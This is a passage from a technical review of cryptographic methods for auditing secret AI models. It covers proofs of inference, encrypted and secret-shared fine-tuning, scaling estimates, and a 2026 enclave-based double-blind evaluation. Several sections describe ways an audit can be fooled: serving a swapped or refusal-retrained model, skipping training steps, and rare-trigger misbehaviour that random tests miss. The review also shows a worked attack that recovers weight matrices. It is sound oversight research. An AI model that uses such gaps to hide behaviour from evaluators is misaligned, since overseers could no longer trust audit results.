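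To fix this, Luck and colleagues define stricter security requirements for such certificates and give a general protocol template that provably meets them. The most obvious precaution for an auditor is to have the developer commit to its weights before anyone draws the questions at random, so that it cannot train the model to fit them. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time would then answer all ten of ten fresh questions correctly only about six times in a million.

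Fresh questions are much less useful for finding behaviour that has a rare trigger. If a model misbehaves on one question in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random questions misses the problem about nine times out of ten. The auditor has to search for such behaviour deliberately, and a proof only confirms what the model did on the questions the auditor asked.

### Whether customers get the same model

Auditing the committed model is of little use if the developer serves customers a different one. The developer could prove that some of the answers it gave customers came from the committed model. Proving every answer would be too expensive, at 70 to 95 times the normal cost, but the auditor could pick a small random sample after the answers have gone out, so that the developer would not know in advance which ones it would have to prove. The developer would also have to serve the integer version to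 everybody, since otherwise some answers would fail the check even if the developer was honest.

Arc, a framework by Lycklama and colleagues, gives each customer a short cryptographic receipt that ties an answer to the model and its training data. If the answer later proves harmful, the customer can request an audit under MPC. The parties then use the receipt to check that the developer has entered the original model. This check is up to 10,000 times as fast as older methods based on hashing or other commitments.

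Without receipts or proofs, an auditor could send the same harmless prompts to the model in the private audit and, posing as an ordinary customer, to the public API. The developer could not pick out these prompts in the audit because it cannot read them. Matching answers would rule out a crude swap, such as a smaller model, but not a version retrained only to refuse dangerous requests, because that version would answer harmless prompts as the public model does.

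The product customers use may add hidden instructions to every prompt, filter the model's answers or give it tools. The developer can change any of these without changing the commitment to the weights, so the developer and the auditor have to agree on which ones the audit includes.

### Why a proof does not replace private inference

A zero-knowledge proof of inference hides the weights from the auditor, but the developer sees every question because it runs the model on unencrypted inputs.

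| Method | Developer cannot read the questions | Auditor cannot read the weights | Detects rule-breaking | Fixes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof with a commitment | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HE with unencrypted weights | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Semi-honest MPC | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maliciously secure MPC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maliciously secure MPC with a commitment check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

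An audit between parties who distrust each other needs everything in the last row. Mosformer provides all of it except the commitment check, but only for models the size of BERT and GPT-2. With homomorphic encryption, the developer could in principle prove that it computed correctly on the ciphertexts with the committed weights, but the proof would multiply the time of an encrypted computation that is already very slow. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) combines privacy with verification for models as large as Llama 2-70B, but it assumes the weights are public.

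If the auditor doesn't need to reuse its questions, using a proof alone takes less computation. The developer commits to the model, the auditor reveals the questions, and the developer proves that its answers came from the committed model. The auditor then needs new questions for the next test, which is acceptable for arithmetic problems but not for dangerous material that took experts months to write.

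When the questions must stay secret, the auditor could use proofs to spot-check a private run. The auditor would mix disposable questions with the secret ones, encrypt them all, reveal only the disposable ones after the run, and ask the developer to prove how the committed model answers them. If the developer had used another model for the private run, some of its answers would probably differ from the proven ones. The disposable questions would have to closely resemble the secret ones, because otherwise the developer could use a model that differs from the committed one only on the secret kind. Pal and colleagues argue more generally that private inference can make verification require little computation.

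## Experiments in fine-tuning under encryption or secret sharing

To learn what a hidden model could do after more training, an auditor has to train weights it cannot see. Each training step runs the same forward pass as private inference, followed by a backward pass and a weight update. Only a few research teams have tried this under cryptographic protection. The largest model they have used has about one billion parameters, and only one of the four main experiments uses cryptography to hide the base model's weights.

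### The backward pass

Suppose the model classifies a text and gives the classes probabilities $p$, while $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0s elsewhere. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$. The program then carries the gradient back through the layers. For a layer with a LoRA adapter that computes $z = (W + BA)x$, let $\delta$ be the gradient with respect to $z$. Then

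$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \delta\,(Ax)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = (B^{\top}\delta)\,x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = (W + BA)^{\top}\delta .$$

The gradients for $A$ and $B$ update the adapter, and the layer below needs the gradient for $x$. Both $x$ and $\delta$ depend on the auditor's data, so the products used to compute these gradients need the same protection as those in the forward pass.

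Fine-tuning also requires the derivatives of the non-linear functions. If softmax produced the vector $s$ and the gradient with respect to $s$ is $\delta_s$, the gradient with respect to the attention scores is $s \odot (\delta_s - (s \cdot \delta_s)\mathbf{1})$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This formula contains no exponential or division, so a protocol that has stored $s$ in encrypted or shared form can compute it using only additions and multiplications.

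### Adam and the range of numbers

Most fine-tuning uses an optimizer called Adam, which keeps two running averages for every trained weight $w$, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the gradient's square:

$$m_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{v_{\text{new}}}+\epsilon}.$$

Adam's two running averages typically use decay factors of 0.9 and 0.999, and Adam corrects both averages in the first steps because they start at zero. Dividing by $\sqrt v$ makes the steps about the same size for weights with small and large gradients. Under encryption or secret sharing, it also requires computing a square root and a division for every trained weight at every step.

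The squares of the gradients can be too small to represent. If $g = 0.001$ in the first step, $v$ is $10^{-9}$, but the smallest positive fixed-point number with 16 fractional bits is about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$. The protocol would round $v$ to zero and then divide by a number close to zero. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on film reviews, 91 per cent of the values of $v$ were below this limit. Their system, VeilTune, multiplies the gradient by 8,192 before the update, which raises $v$ in the example to 0.067. Both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ grow 8,192 times, so the factor cancels in $m/\sqrt v$.

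Other numbers are too large to truncate reliably. Some coordinates in the upper layers of RoBERTa-large reach about 1,500, and normalization squares them. Xie and colleagues estimate that local truncation of a product that large fails about once in a thousand times. A failure typically produces gradient entries around 10 million, while normal entries are around one or smaller.

Such an error spoils only one answer in inference, but in training it persists in Adam's running averages of the gradient ($m$) and the squared gradient ($v$). Suppose one gradient entry is computed as 10 million and its square does not overflow. Then $v$ jumps to $10^{11}$ and shrinks by only 0.1 per cent per step, while $m$ shrinks by 10 per cent. The weight first moves in a meaningless direction at up to three times the normal pace. After that it hardly moves, because Adam divides every new gradient by the square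 root of $v$, about 300,000. A run of 150 steps ends long before $v$ recovers.

Under CKKS, the division in Adam's update is difficult because a polynomial has to approximate it over a wide range of inputs. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, Rho and colleagues replaced Adam's denominator, $\sqrt v + \epsilon$, with $\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$, so that the server evaluates one inverse square root instead of a root and a reciprocal. They also raised $\epsilon$ from $10^{-12}$ in their unencrypted runs to between 0.0002 and 0.4, depending on the task. Even with these changes, the inverse square root took a polynomial of degree 127 and three iterations of Newton's method. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, the denominator barely changes unless the gradients are large, so Adam probably loses most of its ability to adjust the step size for each weight.

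### Why LoRA helps under encryption

In ordinary fine-tuning, people use LoRA mainly to save memory, since Adam stores two extra numbers for every trained weight. Rho and colleagues had another reason. Their server holds the base weights $W$ unencrypted, but any change that it learns from the auditor's data has to stay encrypted. With full fine-tuning, a layer computes

$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W\,x .$$

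Only $x$ is encrypted in the product $Wx$, but both factors are encrypted in $\Delta W\,x$, which takes several times as long to compute. LoRA factors $\Delta W$ into $BA$, so the slower product becomes $B(Ax)$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and an adapter of rank 2, this replaces one product of encrypted matrices with two products that are each 384 times smaller.

LoRA also leaves the optimizer with far fewer encrypted weights. In Rho and colleagues' two-layer model, they filled 15 ciphertexts, compared with 368 for full fine-tuning. The table gives the model's times in seconds for one 128-token training example on one RTX 4090 graphics processor. The last column is for a version that also replaces softmax with a simpler function, the Gaussian kernel.

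| Part of the step | Full fine-tuning, softmax | LoRA, softmax | LoRA, Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, forward and backward | 169 | 65 | 49 |
| Classifier on top | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Optimizer | 253 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 424 | 77 | 61 |

LoRA saved 347 seconds, and 70 per cent of that came from the optimizer. The rest came from smaller matrix products, and this part of the saving depends on $W$ being unencrypted. If the developer encrypted $W$ as well, $Wx$ would be a large product of two encrypted matrices, which LoRA would not shrink.

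The optimizer matters just as much under secret sharing. VeilTune's Adam exchanges 3.3 GB per step for an adapter of about 131,000 parameters, or 25 KB per parameter. At that rate, updating all 355 million weights of RoBERTa-large would require exchanging about 9 TB per step.

### A two-layer model under CKKS

In Rho and colleagues' experiment, the auditor holds the data, the key and the embedding table, while the developer's server holds the base weights and the encrypted adapter. This split is attractive for an audit because the developer cannot decrypt the adapter and the auditor does not have the base model, so neither can use the fine-tuned model alone.

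Attention normally compares a query $q$ with a key $k$ through softmax. Rho and colleagues used $e^{-\lVert q-k\rVert^2/(2\sqrt n)}$ instead, where $n$ is the width of the model. The exponent is never positive, so the result cannot exceed 1, and the server does not have to find a maximum or divide by a sum. This cut the time for 12 attention matrices from 9.0 seconds to 1.4. But the team pre-trained its own model, and in the last 100 steps it added a penalty for numbers outside the ranges that the polynomial approximations could handle. A developer would have to retrain an existing language model before fine-tuning it this way.

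The experiments ran on eight RTX 4090s, each working on one example at a time. One pass over the training data took 7.1 hours for MRPC, a task with about 3,700 sentence pairs, and 202 hours for QNLI, which has about 105,000 pairs. Full fine-tuning with softmax would have taken 29 hours for MRPC and 822 hours for QNLI.

The LoRA model fine-tuned under encryption averaged 0.662 on six language tasks, compared with 0.707 for ordinary full fine-tuning with softmax. Rho and colleagues call the loss minimal, but accuracy on film reviews fell from 89.9 to 81.9 per cent. LoRA accounts for most of the drop in the average, since the same LoRA setup without encryption scored 0.677. The unencrypted scores are also the best of ten runs, which inflates them.

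In *FELID* (November 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues kept this two-layer model and training procedure but reorganized the encrypted arithmetic. They interleave the examples of a batch in the same ciphertexts, which reduces the number of slot rotations and multiplications that need key switching by a factor of about 30. They also evaluate activation functions during bootstrapping. One batch of 16 examples takes 650 seconds, which they report as eight times as fast as Rho and colleagues' method. They presumably reran the older method under their own conditions to get that factor, because the published times add up to only about 820 seconds for 16 examples on one processor. The base weights are still unencrypted on the server.

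*PrivTuner with Homomorphic Encryption and LoRA* (Li, Yu and Zhao, 2024), often cited as an encrypted fine-tuning system, does not explain how the server computes the adapter's gradient, which is the hardest step. The server runs BERT-Tiny, a very small model, on encrypted data. The client decrypts the predictions, computes the loss and sends it back unencrypted. The server is then supposed to update the adapter by "a standard fine-tuning process". But the loss is a single number, and the gradient for $A$ also depends on the activations $x$, which the server has only as ciphertexts. The paper's experiments mostly concern saving energy on wireless devices.

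### Letting the client decrypt every layer

*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues at the encryption software company Zama, 2025) describes a method that avoids both bootstrapping and encrypted optimizers by giving most steps to the owner of the data, here the auditor. The auditor keeps the data and the adapter on its own machine. For every product with a base weight matrix $W$, the auditor encrypts the activation $x$ and sends it to the server, which multiplies it by $W$ and returns the result. The auditor decrypts $Wx$, adds the adapter's output $BAx$, applies softmax or the activation function on unencrypted values, and encrypts the input for the next product. The backward pass uses the server in the same way.

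The team tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, the largest model in these experiments. One step on one 16-token text took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop graphics processor, or 216 seconds per token. A data-centre processor would be much faster, and the server could divide the tokens among several machines. The evidence that training works comes mostly from unencrypted runs. In those runs, perplexity after 2,500 steps was 1.2391 with 8-bit integers and 1.2381 at full precision. The team compared only the first five steps under encryption, and the loss closely followed that of the unencrypted run. At 58 minutes per step, all 2,500 steps would have taken 100 days.

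The base weights are public in this design, and they have to be. The auditor knows both the input and the output of every matrix, so it can solve for the matrix. Suppose the developer's secret is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the auditor sends the activations $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 1)$. It decrypts $(0, 13)$ and $(5, 14)$. Writing the inputs as the columns of $X$ and the results as the columns of $Y$, it knows that $Y = WX$, and therefore

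$$W = YX^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 0.6 \\ 0.4 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Most weight matrices in Llama-3.2-1B take inputs of 2,048 numbers, so 2,048 independent token vectors are enough. At 16 tokens per step, the auditor would have them for all these matrices after 128 steps of honest training. The widest matrices take 8,192 inputs and would need 512 steps. The encryption leaves errors in the low bits of each result, but the auditor could average out much of this noise by using more tokens.

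The random masks of a hybrid protocol would prevent this attack. But the auditor could then no longer apply softmax by itself, so the two sides would need MPC for every non-linear function.

### Tuning a prompt without a backward pass

In *SecP-Tuning*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first measured full fine-tuning under MPC. They used the 24-layer RoBERTa-large on 512-token texts, over a 3-gigabit network with a round trip of 0.8 milliseconds.

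| Stage of one training step | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 216 s | 260 GB |
| Backward pass | 555 s | 691 GB |
| Optimizer | 21 s | 19 GB |

The three stages add up to 792 seconds, or about 13 minutes, and 971 GB. The paper gives a total of 652 seconds, or about 10 minutes, but this looks like a mistake, because it also reports that the backward pass and optimizer take 73 per cent of the time, which fits only the larger total. The optimizer's 19 GB is surprisingly little for 355 million weights, at 54 bytes each, so the update rule was probably simpler than VeilTune's version of Adam.

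Luo and colleagues then removed the backward pass. Their system leaves the model unchanged and tunes a prompt of 50 artificial token vectors placed in front of each text. An algorithm called CMA-ES proposes 20 candidate prompts, the model runs on each, and the algorithm moves its next proposals towards the candidates with the lowest loss. To keep the search manageable, CMA-ES varies 500 numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into the full prompt.

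Two servers that do not collude hold shares of the model and run the forward passes. The data owner, who would be the auditor, sends them shares of its inputs and receives the model's scores. It then computes the loss and the next prompts locally in plaintext. The developer never learns the tuned prompt.

To speed up the forward pass, Luo and colleagues also replaced softmax attention with an approximation built from cosines. MPC can compute a cosine in one exchange. A trusted party prepares shares of a random number $t$, of $\sin t$ and of $\cos t$. The servers open $d = x + t$, which hides $x$, and use

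$$\cos x = \sin d\,\sin t + \cos d\,\cos t .$$

Each server can compute $\sin d$ and $\cos d$, so it only has to multiply its shares by known numbers. One iteration then took 55 seconds and 57 GB, compared with 174 seconds and 205 GB with ordinary softmax.

The approximation substantially reduces accuracy on some tasks. Accuracy on Yelp reviews was 91.5 per cent with softmax and 85.2 per cent with the approximation. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the finished system scored 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Prompt tuning is also less useful to an auditor than fine-tuning because it leaves the weights unchanged. If a tuned prompt fails to bring out a dangerous skill, that is weak evidence that further training would also fail.

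Searching without gradients becomes inefficient when there are more parameters to train. Xie and colleagues tested SPSA, a forward-only method that shifts all the adapter's parameters in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and estimates the slope from the two losses. SPSA needed 929 steps to come within one percentage point of its final accuracy on film reviews, while Adam needed 58. Each SPSA step also exchanged more data than a VeilTune step, so SPSA needed about 24 times as much communication.

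### Backpropagation on secret shares

VeilTune runs the forward pass, the backward pass and Adam on secret shares between two parties, using random numbers from a trusted dealer. The base model is public. The auditor supplies the examples, and the developer supplies the adapter and receives the trained version. The auditor sees no intermediate results, which prevents the attack Xie and colleagues used to copy adapters from other protocols. An audit would need a different final step, because the auditor receives no output. The two parties could keep the trained adapter in shares and test it with private inference.

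The experiments used RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class. Each run had 150 steps, or 100 for RTE, with 32 examples per step. The accuracy column compares VeilTune with ordinary training of the same adapter.

| Task | Average length | Online cost per step | Cost of a run | Steps skipped | Accuracy, VeilTune and ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 17 tokens | 59.6 s, 25.9 GB | 2.5 h, 3.9 TB | about 10% | 86.4%, 86.7% |
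| News topics (AG News) | 56 tokens | 146 s, 71.5 GB | 6.1 h, 10.7 TB | about 40% | 87.0%, 87.6% |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 68 tokens | 234 s, 114 GB | 6.5 h, 11.4 TB | about 40% | 65.0%, 66.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 100 tokens | 283 s, 137 GB | 11.8 h, 20.5 TB | about half | 90.3%, 92.0% |

These figures exclude the dealer's preparation, which adds about a quarter to the data. Over a slower link (200 megabits per second, with a 40-millisecond round trip), the run on film reviews took 27.7 hours instead of 2.5.

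The skipped steps are those in which a truncation failed. Preventing the failures takes extra communication at every product, so VeilTune lets them happen and discards the damage. After the backward pass, the parties compare every gradient entry with 10 under protection and combine the answers into one secret bit $o$, which is 1 if all entries are within bounds. They then update the adapter and both of Adam's averages by

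$$\text{new state} = \text{old state} + o \times (\text{proposed state} - \text{old state}).$$

If $o$ is 0, nothing changes, and neither side learns that the step failed. Without this check, the 38 corrupted steps in one RTE run left its accuracy at 52.7 per cent instead of 65.7.

Ordinary training was almost as accurate with the same steps left out, so skipping them did little harm here. Longer sequences are a bigger concern. If half the steps survive at 100 tokens and failures are independent, only about one in a thousand would survive at 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on long documents would therefore need exact truncation or a larger ring, and both take more communication.

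### Why the two backward passes differ so much

In Luo and colleagues' full fine-tuning, the backward pass exchanged 2.7 times as much data as the forward pass. In VeilTune, the backward pass exchanged about one seventh as much data as the forward pass and took about a fifth as long.

VeilTune's base weights are public, so each party can multiply its own share of the gradient by $W^{\top}$ without sending anything. Luo and colleagues keep $W$ in shares, so every such product requires the parties to exchange data.

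VeilTune also stores values during the forward pass, including the softmax outputs and the derivative of GELU, so that the backward pass needs only multiplications. This moves some of the work into the forward pass, so the "one seventh" figure slightly understates the work needed for the backward pass. Luo and colleagues used CrypTen's standard operations, and they say softmax, GELU and normalization need computationally heavy approximations again in the backward pass. The number of trained weights seems to matter less. When they froze every weight and trained only a prompt by ordinary gradients, the backward pass took 605 seconds, even longer than before.

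The ratio is different again under CKKS, where Rho and colleagues' backward pass took 11.7 seconds per layer and their forward pass took 12.9. The derivatives of the attention function and ReLU took only 0.04 seconds because they reused stored values. But a ciphertext product requires substantial computation even when $W$ is unencrypted, and matrix products took up about half of the backward pass.

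### Which weights were secret

| Experiment | Base weights | What the training changes | What the auditor sees during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rho and colleagues | Unencrypted on the developer's server | Adapter on the server, encrypted under the auditor's key | Nothing from inside the model |
| Frery and colleagues | Public | Adapter on the auditor's machine | Every product with a weight matrix |
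| Luo and colleagues | Shared between two servers | Prompt on the auditor's machine | The model's scores for each candidate prompt |
| Xie and colleagues | Public | Adapter in shares, opened to the developer at the end | Nothing |

Luo and colleagues' system is the exception. It treats the weights of RoBERTa-large, a public model, as the developer's secret, and the measured times include the work of hiding them. The data owner still needs one part of the weights, the embedding table, because it combines the prompt with the embeddings of its own texts. It also sees scores from up to 8,000 queries, each covering a batch of examples, and can use them to imitate the model.

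This difference undermines the most quoted comparison between the systems. For a run on film reviews, Xie and colleagues report that VeilTune takes 2.5 hours and exchanges 3.9 TB of data. They give SecP-Tuning's time as 8.8 hours, with 14.2 TB exchanged, while full fine-tuning needs 65.9 hours and exchanges 67.4 TB. The last two sets of figures come from Luo and colleagues' paper, which used similar hardware and the same network speed. But VeilTune protects much less of the model. Its adapter sits in the last eight of the 24 layers and the base weights are public, so the data owner computes the first 16 layers in the clear. If the base model were secret, all 24 layers would have to run under MPC, and every product with $W$ would need communication.

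For an auditor who wants to fine-tune a secret model, the closest match is therefore full fine-tuning on secret shares, the slow baseline that both teams set out to beat. It keeps the weights of all layers hidden and trains them with gradients. Fine-tuning a 355-million-parameter model this way on texts of 47 tokens took nearly three days.

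## Whether a large secret model can be fine-tuned privately

A model with 70 billion parameters is about 200 times as large as the one in that three-day run. Nobody has fine-tuned a secret model anywhere near that size under cryptographic protection, so the case for feasibility has to argue from small experiments. It rests on four premises:

1. Research teams have already fine-tuned small models privately.
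2. The cost of each training step is falling.
3. Adapters keep the trained part of the model small.
4. An audit needs only a few training steps.

### How well the premises hold up

The experiments on small models cover the audit setting, including the version without a helper. In *Pencil*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers between a model owner and a data owner, using homomorphic encryption for the matrix products and secret sharing for the other functions. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, within eight hours. A 70-billion-parameter model is about 3,000 times as large. The data owner saw the model's predictions on its own examples. The model owner received the updated weights after every step, so a developer could study how the auditor's data changed the model, though the data owner can add noise to the updates to limit this.

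Training steps are getting faster, but by less than the reported speedups suggest. Zhang and colleagues measured their eightfold speedup for encrypted fine-tuning against a rerun of Rho and colleagues' method in open-source software on an H200 processor, where a slot rotation takes almost six times as long as in the proprietary library Rho and colleagues used. The new method takes only about a fifth less time than Rho and colleagues' published result, though it would probably run much faster in the proprietary library.

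Under secret sharing, Xie and colleagues reduced the traffic of a training step by a factor of 2.4 compared with standard operations. Most of the reduction came from dropping padding, the filler tokens that bring short texts up to a common length, and from skipping parts of the last layer that a classifier doesn't need. Neither helps much if every example is about 500 tokens long and the model is being trained to write text.

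Adapters mainly reduce the optimizer's work. In VeilTune, Xie and colleagues' system, the optimizer accounts for 3.3 GB of the 25.9 GB in each step, and the forward pass accounts for 19.7 GB. The forward pass has to run through the protected layers no matter how few weights the parties train. In *SecP-Tuning*, the parties exchanged 1,116 GB per step when training only a prompt with ordinary gradients, more than the 971 GB for training the whole model, because the prompt makes every text longer.

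The premise about the number of steps is plausible for a single run, since VeilTune's adapter came close to its final accuracy after 58 steps. But somebody must choose the run's settings, and Xie and colleagues chose their learning rate by training without encryption first. Training can also fail late. In unencrypted trials by Frery and colleagues, one 8-bit rounding scheme worked for about 700 steps and then became unstable, and a 16-bit scheme began to deteriorate around step 2,000. If private training fails to bring out a dangerous skill, the auditor has to work out whether the model lacks the skill or the training went wrong. Trying the same data and settings on an open model first would help, but it would not settle the question.

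### A scaling estimate

The following estimate, which does not come from any published source, scales up the traffic from VeilTune's training step on film reviews to a model with the shape of Llama-3-70B, trained once on each of 1,000 examples of 500 tokens. It leaves out the 3.3 GB for the optimizer, which depends on the size of the adapter and the number of steps, and assumes the remaining traffic grows in proportion to the number of layers, their width and the number of tokens.

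| | VeilTune's step | 70-billion-parameter model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected layers | 8 | 80 | 10 |
| Width | 1,024 | 8,192 | 8 |
| Tokens | 32 × 17 = 544 | 1,000 × 500 = 500,000 | 919 |
| Traffic | 22.6 GB | 1.66 million GB | 73,500 |

All 80 layers need protection because the auditor cannot run any of them itself.

Sending 1.66 petabytes takes 51 days at 3 gigabits per second, or a day and a half at 100 gigabits per second. Scaling the step's measured time instead of its traffic gives 45 days at the slower speed. This estimate is lower because the published traffic apparently counts both directions, which the network can carry at the same time.

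Even with the faster connection, the total would be more than a day and a half, because the processors also need time. A comparison of VeilTune's times on a fast and a slow network suggests that computing takes about 17 of the step's 53 seconds. At the larger scale, computing would take two weeks on one A100 per side, and probably longer, because the work in matrix products grows with the square of the width. Each party would need several processors to benefit from the faster connection.

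VeilTune's results fit well with the assumption that traffic grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Traffic is about 42 MB per token both for film reviews averaging 17 tokens and for Yelp reviews averaging 100. The assumptions about layers and width are untested because all of VeilTune's runs used the same model.

### What the estimate leaves out

If the base weights were secret, VeilTune's parties would have to compute products with them jointly instead of locally. Das and colleagues note that secret-shared weights make these products more demanding, but the extra traffic may be modest here. With Beaver's method, the parties open a masked copy of the weights, which takes 560 GB for 70 billion 64-bit numbers. LoRA leaves those weights unchanged, so the parties can open the masked copy once and use it throughout. Reusing the mask is safe here because it always hides the same numbers.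 After that, the parties open only masked activations and gradients, which adds about 90 TB, or 5 per cent, to the traffic. The dealer has more work, because it must prepare matching random matrices for every product.

The number of attention scores grows with the square of the text length. In VeilTune's runs on texts of up to 128 tokens, softmax traffic works out to about 500 bytes per score. At that rate, softmax on 500-token examples would take about 640 TB, but the estimate includes only about 230 TB for it. The difference would add a quarter to the total. With examples of several thousand tokens, softmax would account for most of the traffic.

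VeilTune discards any step in which a truncation fails, and it discarded about half its steps on Yelp reviews. One 500-token example in the larger model requires about 12 times as many truncations as a whole Yelp step. If each truncation is equally likely to fail, only about one step in 6,000 would survive, even with a single example per step. VeilTune's approach therefore cannot work at this size. The parties would need either exact truncation, which adds communication to every product, or longer shares. Doubling the shares to 128 bits would roughly double the traffic.

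With these three corrections, the total is about 4.3 petabytes and the run takes about four months at 3 gigabits per second. The dealer's random numbers add about a quarter to the traffic.

*SecP-Tuning* measured full fine-tuning with secret weights and 512-token texts, which allows a rough check of the estimate. If each step covered one text, the same scaling gives about 230 days at 3 gigabits per second. That is twice the earlier estimate, but the measurements used standard operations that later work has improved.

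The auditor also has to test the fine-tuned model under cryptographic protection. At the speed Das and colleagues project for Sigma, 1,000 multiple-choice questions would take 32 hours and use 1.4 petabytes of keys. To show that the fine-tuning made a difference, the auditor has to run the same test on the original model, which doubles both figures.

All of this assumes that both sides follow the protocol. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues roughly estimated that training an image network with only eight layers under malicious security, which protects against parties who deviate from the protocol, would take up to 5 petabytes of communication.

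### Three meanings of "feasible"

A large secret model can in principle be fine-tuned privately, and no theoretical obstacle appears at 70 billion parameters. MPC can carry out any computation, and the small experiments have run every part of a training step privately.

Somebody might still pay to do it once. Transferring 4.3 petabytes would cost about $390,000 at the nine cents per gigabyte implied by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' figures, or $86,000 at the two cents Huang and colleagues used for a fast connection. A government that wanted to know whether a model could be trained to help with a biological attack might well accept that cost and a wait of four months. If the machines were close together, with a 100-gigabit link and eight or more processors on each side, the run might take only a week or two. The money is probably a smaller obstacle than the trust required. The developer would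 have to accept a dealer and an auditor who could together recover its weights, and the auditor would have to believe that the developer followed the protocol. The engineering risk is also considerable, because the largest dense model that anyone has run under full protection, even without fine-tuning it, has 13 billion parameters.

An eight-billion-parameter model is a more realistic first target. The same scaling gives nine days at 3 gigabits per second, or three to four weeks with the corrections.

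Repeated exploratory fine-tuning is impractical at 70 billion parameters. An auditor who wants to find out what a model can be made to do usually tries several datasets and settings, adjusting each run based on the last. Twenty runs would take almost seven years on the slow connection, at four months each, and nine months on the fast one, at two weeks each. Even in nine months, the developer would probably have released a newer model. A tenfold speedup would make this work practical on the fast connection but not on the slow one.

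### Alternatives to joint training

Three other arrangements avoid some of this cost. Each gives up part of the protection or part of what the auditor could learn.

The developer can fine-tune its unencrypted model on data that the auditor has encrypted, as in Zhang and colleagues' system. The auditor then tests the result by sending encrypted questions. This method needs neither a dealer nor a fast connection.

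The developer gives up cryptographic protection of the weights and has to share the embedding table. The auditor has no assurance that the training was done properly, because Zhang and colleagues assume the server follows the protocol. A developer could skip most of the training steps, and the auditor would see only a model that seems hard to misuse.

The computation is also very large. If Zhang and colleagues' running time grows in proportion to layers, width and tokens, the 70-billion-parameter run would take about two years on one H200, or eight days on 100 of them. A large developer has that many processors, but nobody has trained more than two layers this way, and the developer would first have to retrain its model to suit the method. Frery and colleagues consider fully encrypted training currently too expensive for large language models.

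The auditor can reveal its data to the developer, which trains on it in the clear at normal speed and then proves in zero knowledge that it did so. zkLoRA, also titled *VeriLoRA* (2025), has produced proofs covering the forward pass, backward pass and weight updates for models with up to 13 billion parameters. If proving time grows in proportion to model size and text length stays the same, proving 1,000 single-example steps for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 50 days on one A100. The proofs do not depend on a network, and the developer can divide the work among many processors.

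This is the only one of the three that protects the auditor against a developer who cheats during training. As with test questions, the developer has to commit to the weights before it sees the data. The order of the examples also matters, so Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system sets it with a public source of random numbers to prevent the developer from choosing a favorable order.

The auditor gives up the secrecy of its fine-tuning data, which may rule out data that describes how to make a weapon. It loses little on a less sensitive question, such as whether a few hundred examples can remove a model's safeguards, because it can write new data each time.

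**Training only the top layers jointly.** The two sides could leave the lower layers unchanged and put the adapter only in the last few. If the whole model is secret, the saving is limited, because the lower layers still have to process the auditor's texts under protection, and in VeilTune the forward pass exchanges about seven times as much data as the backward pass. The saving can be larger when training goes through the examples several times, because the unchanged layers produce the same output each time. The parties can compute that output once, keep it in secret shares and repeat only the top layers.

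Giving the auditor the lower layers to run would save much more computation, but it would reveal most of the weights and make the rest easier to copy. The developer could instead run those layers itself in the clear, but it would then see the auditor's texts.

Training only the top layers also makes the test weaker. On four classification tasks, Xie and colleagues' adapter in the last eight of 24 layers averaged 82.2 per cent accuracy, while *SecP-Tuning* reports results for full fine-tuning that average 80.5. But these tasks had only 16 examples per class, which favours training fewer weights, and they only required the model to choose between a few labels. Recovering a skill that a developer has tried to remove may require changes to lower layers, so a negative result from top-layer training would be weak evidence that full fine-tuning would fail too.

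## Audits done without handing over weights, and where cryptography fits

In 2026, outside evaluators tested a proprietary language model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions. An enclave kept the weights and questions private, so the evaluators used neither MPC nor homomorphic encryption. Cryptography has so far protected only public models, small classifiers and simple calculations on a model's results.

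### Gemini in an enclave

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller models. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). AVERI used prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a reserve that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. The Singapore institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

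In *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the weights and prompts were sent encrypted to a machine in Google's cloud with one Nvidia H100 in confidential mode, which ran the model on decrypted data. PySyft, an open-source library from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange and ran code only after both sides had approved it. The paper's "cryptographic guarantees" are encrypted memory and signed attestations. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5 per cent, citing a 2023 Nvidia article rather than their own timings.

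Both sides also wanted to keep some of their code secret. PySyft lets a party black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Google could not rewrite Gemini's software to meet this condition in the time available, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code would stay hidden and unchecked.

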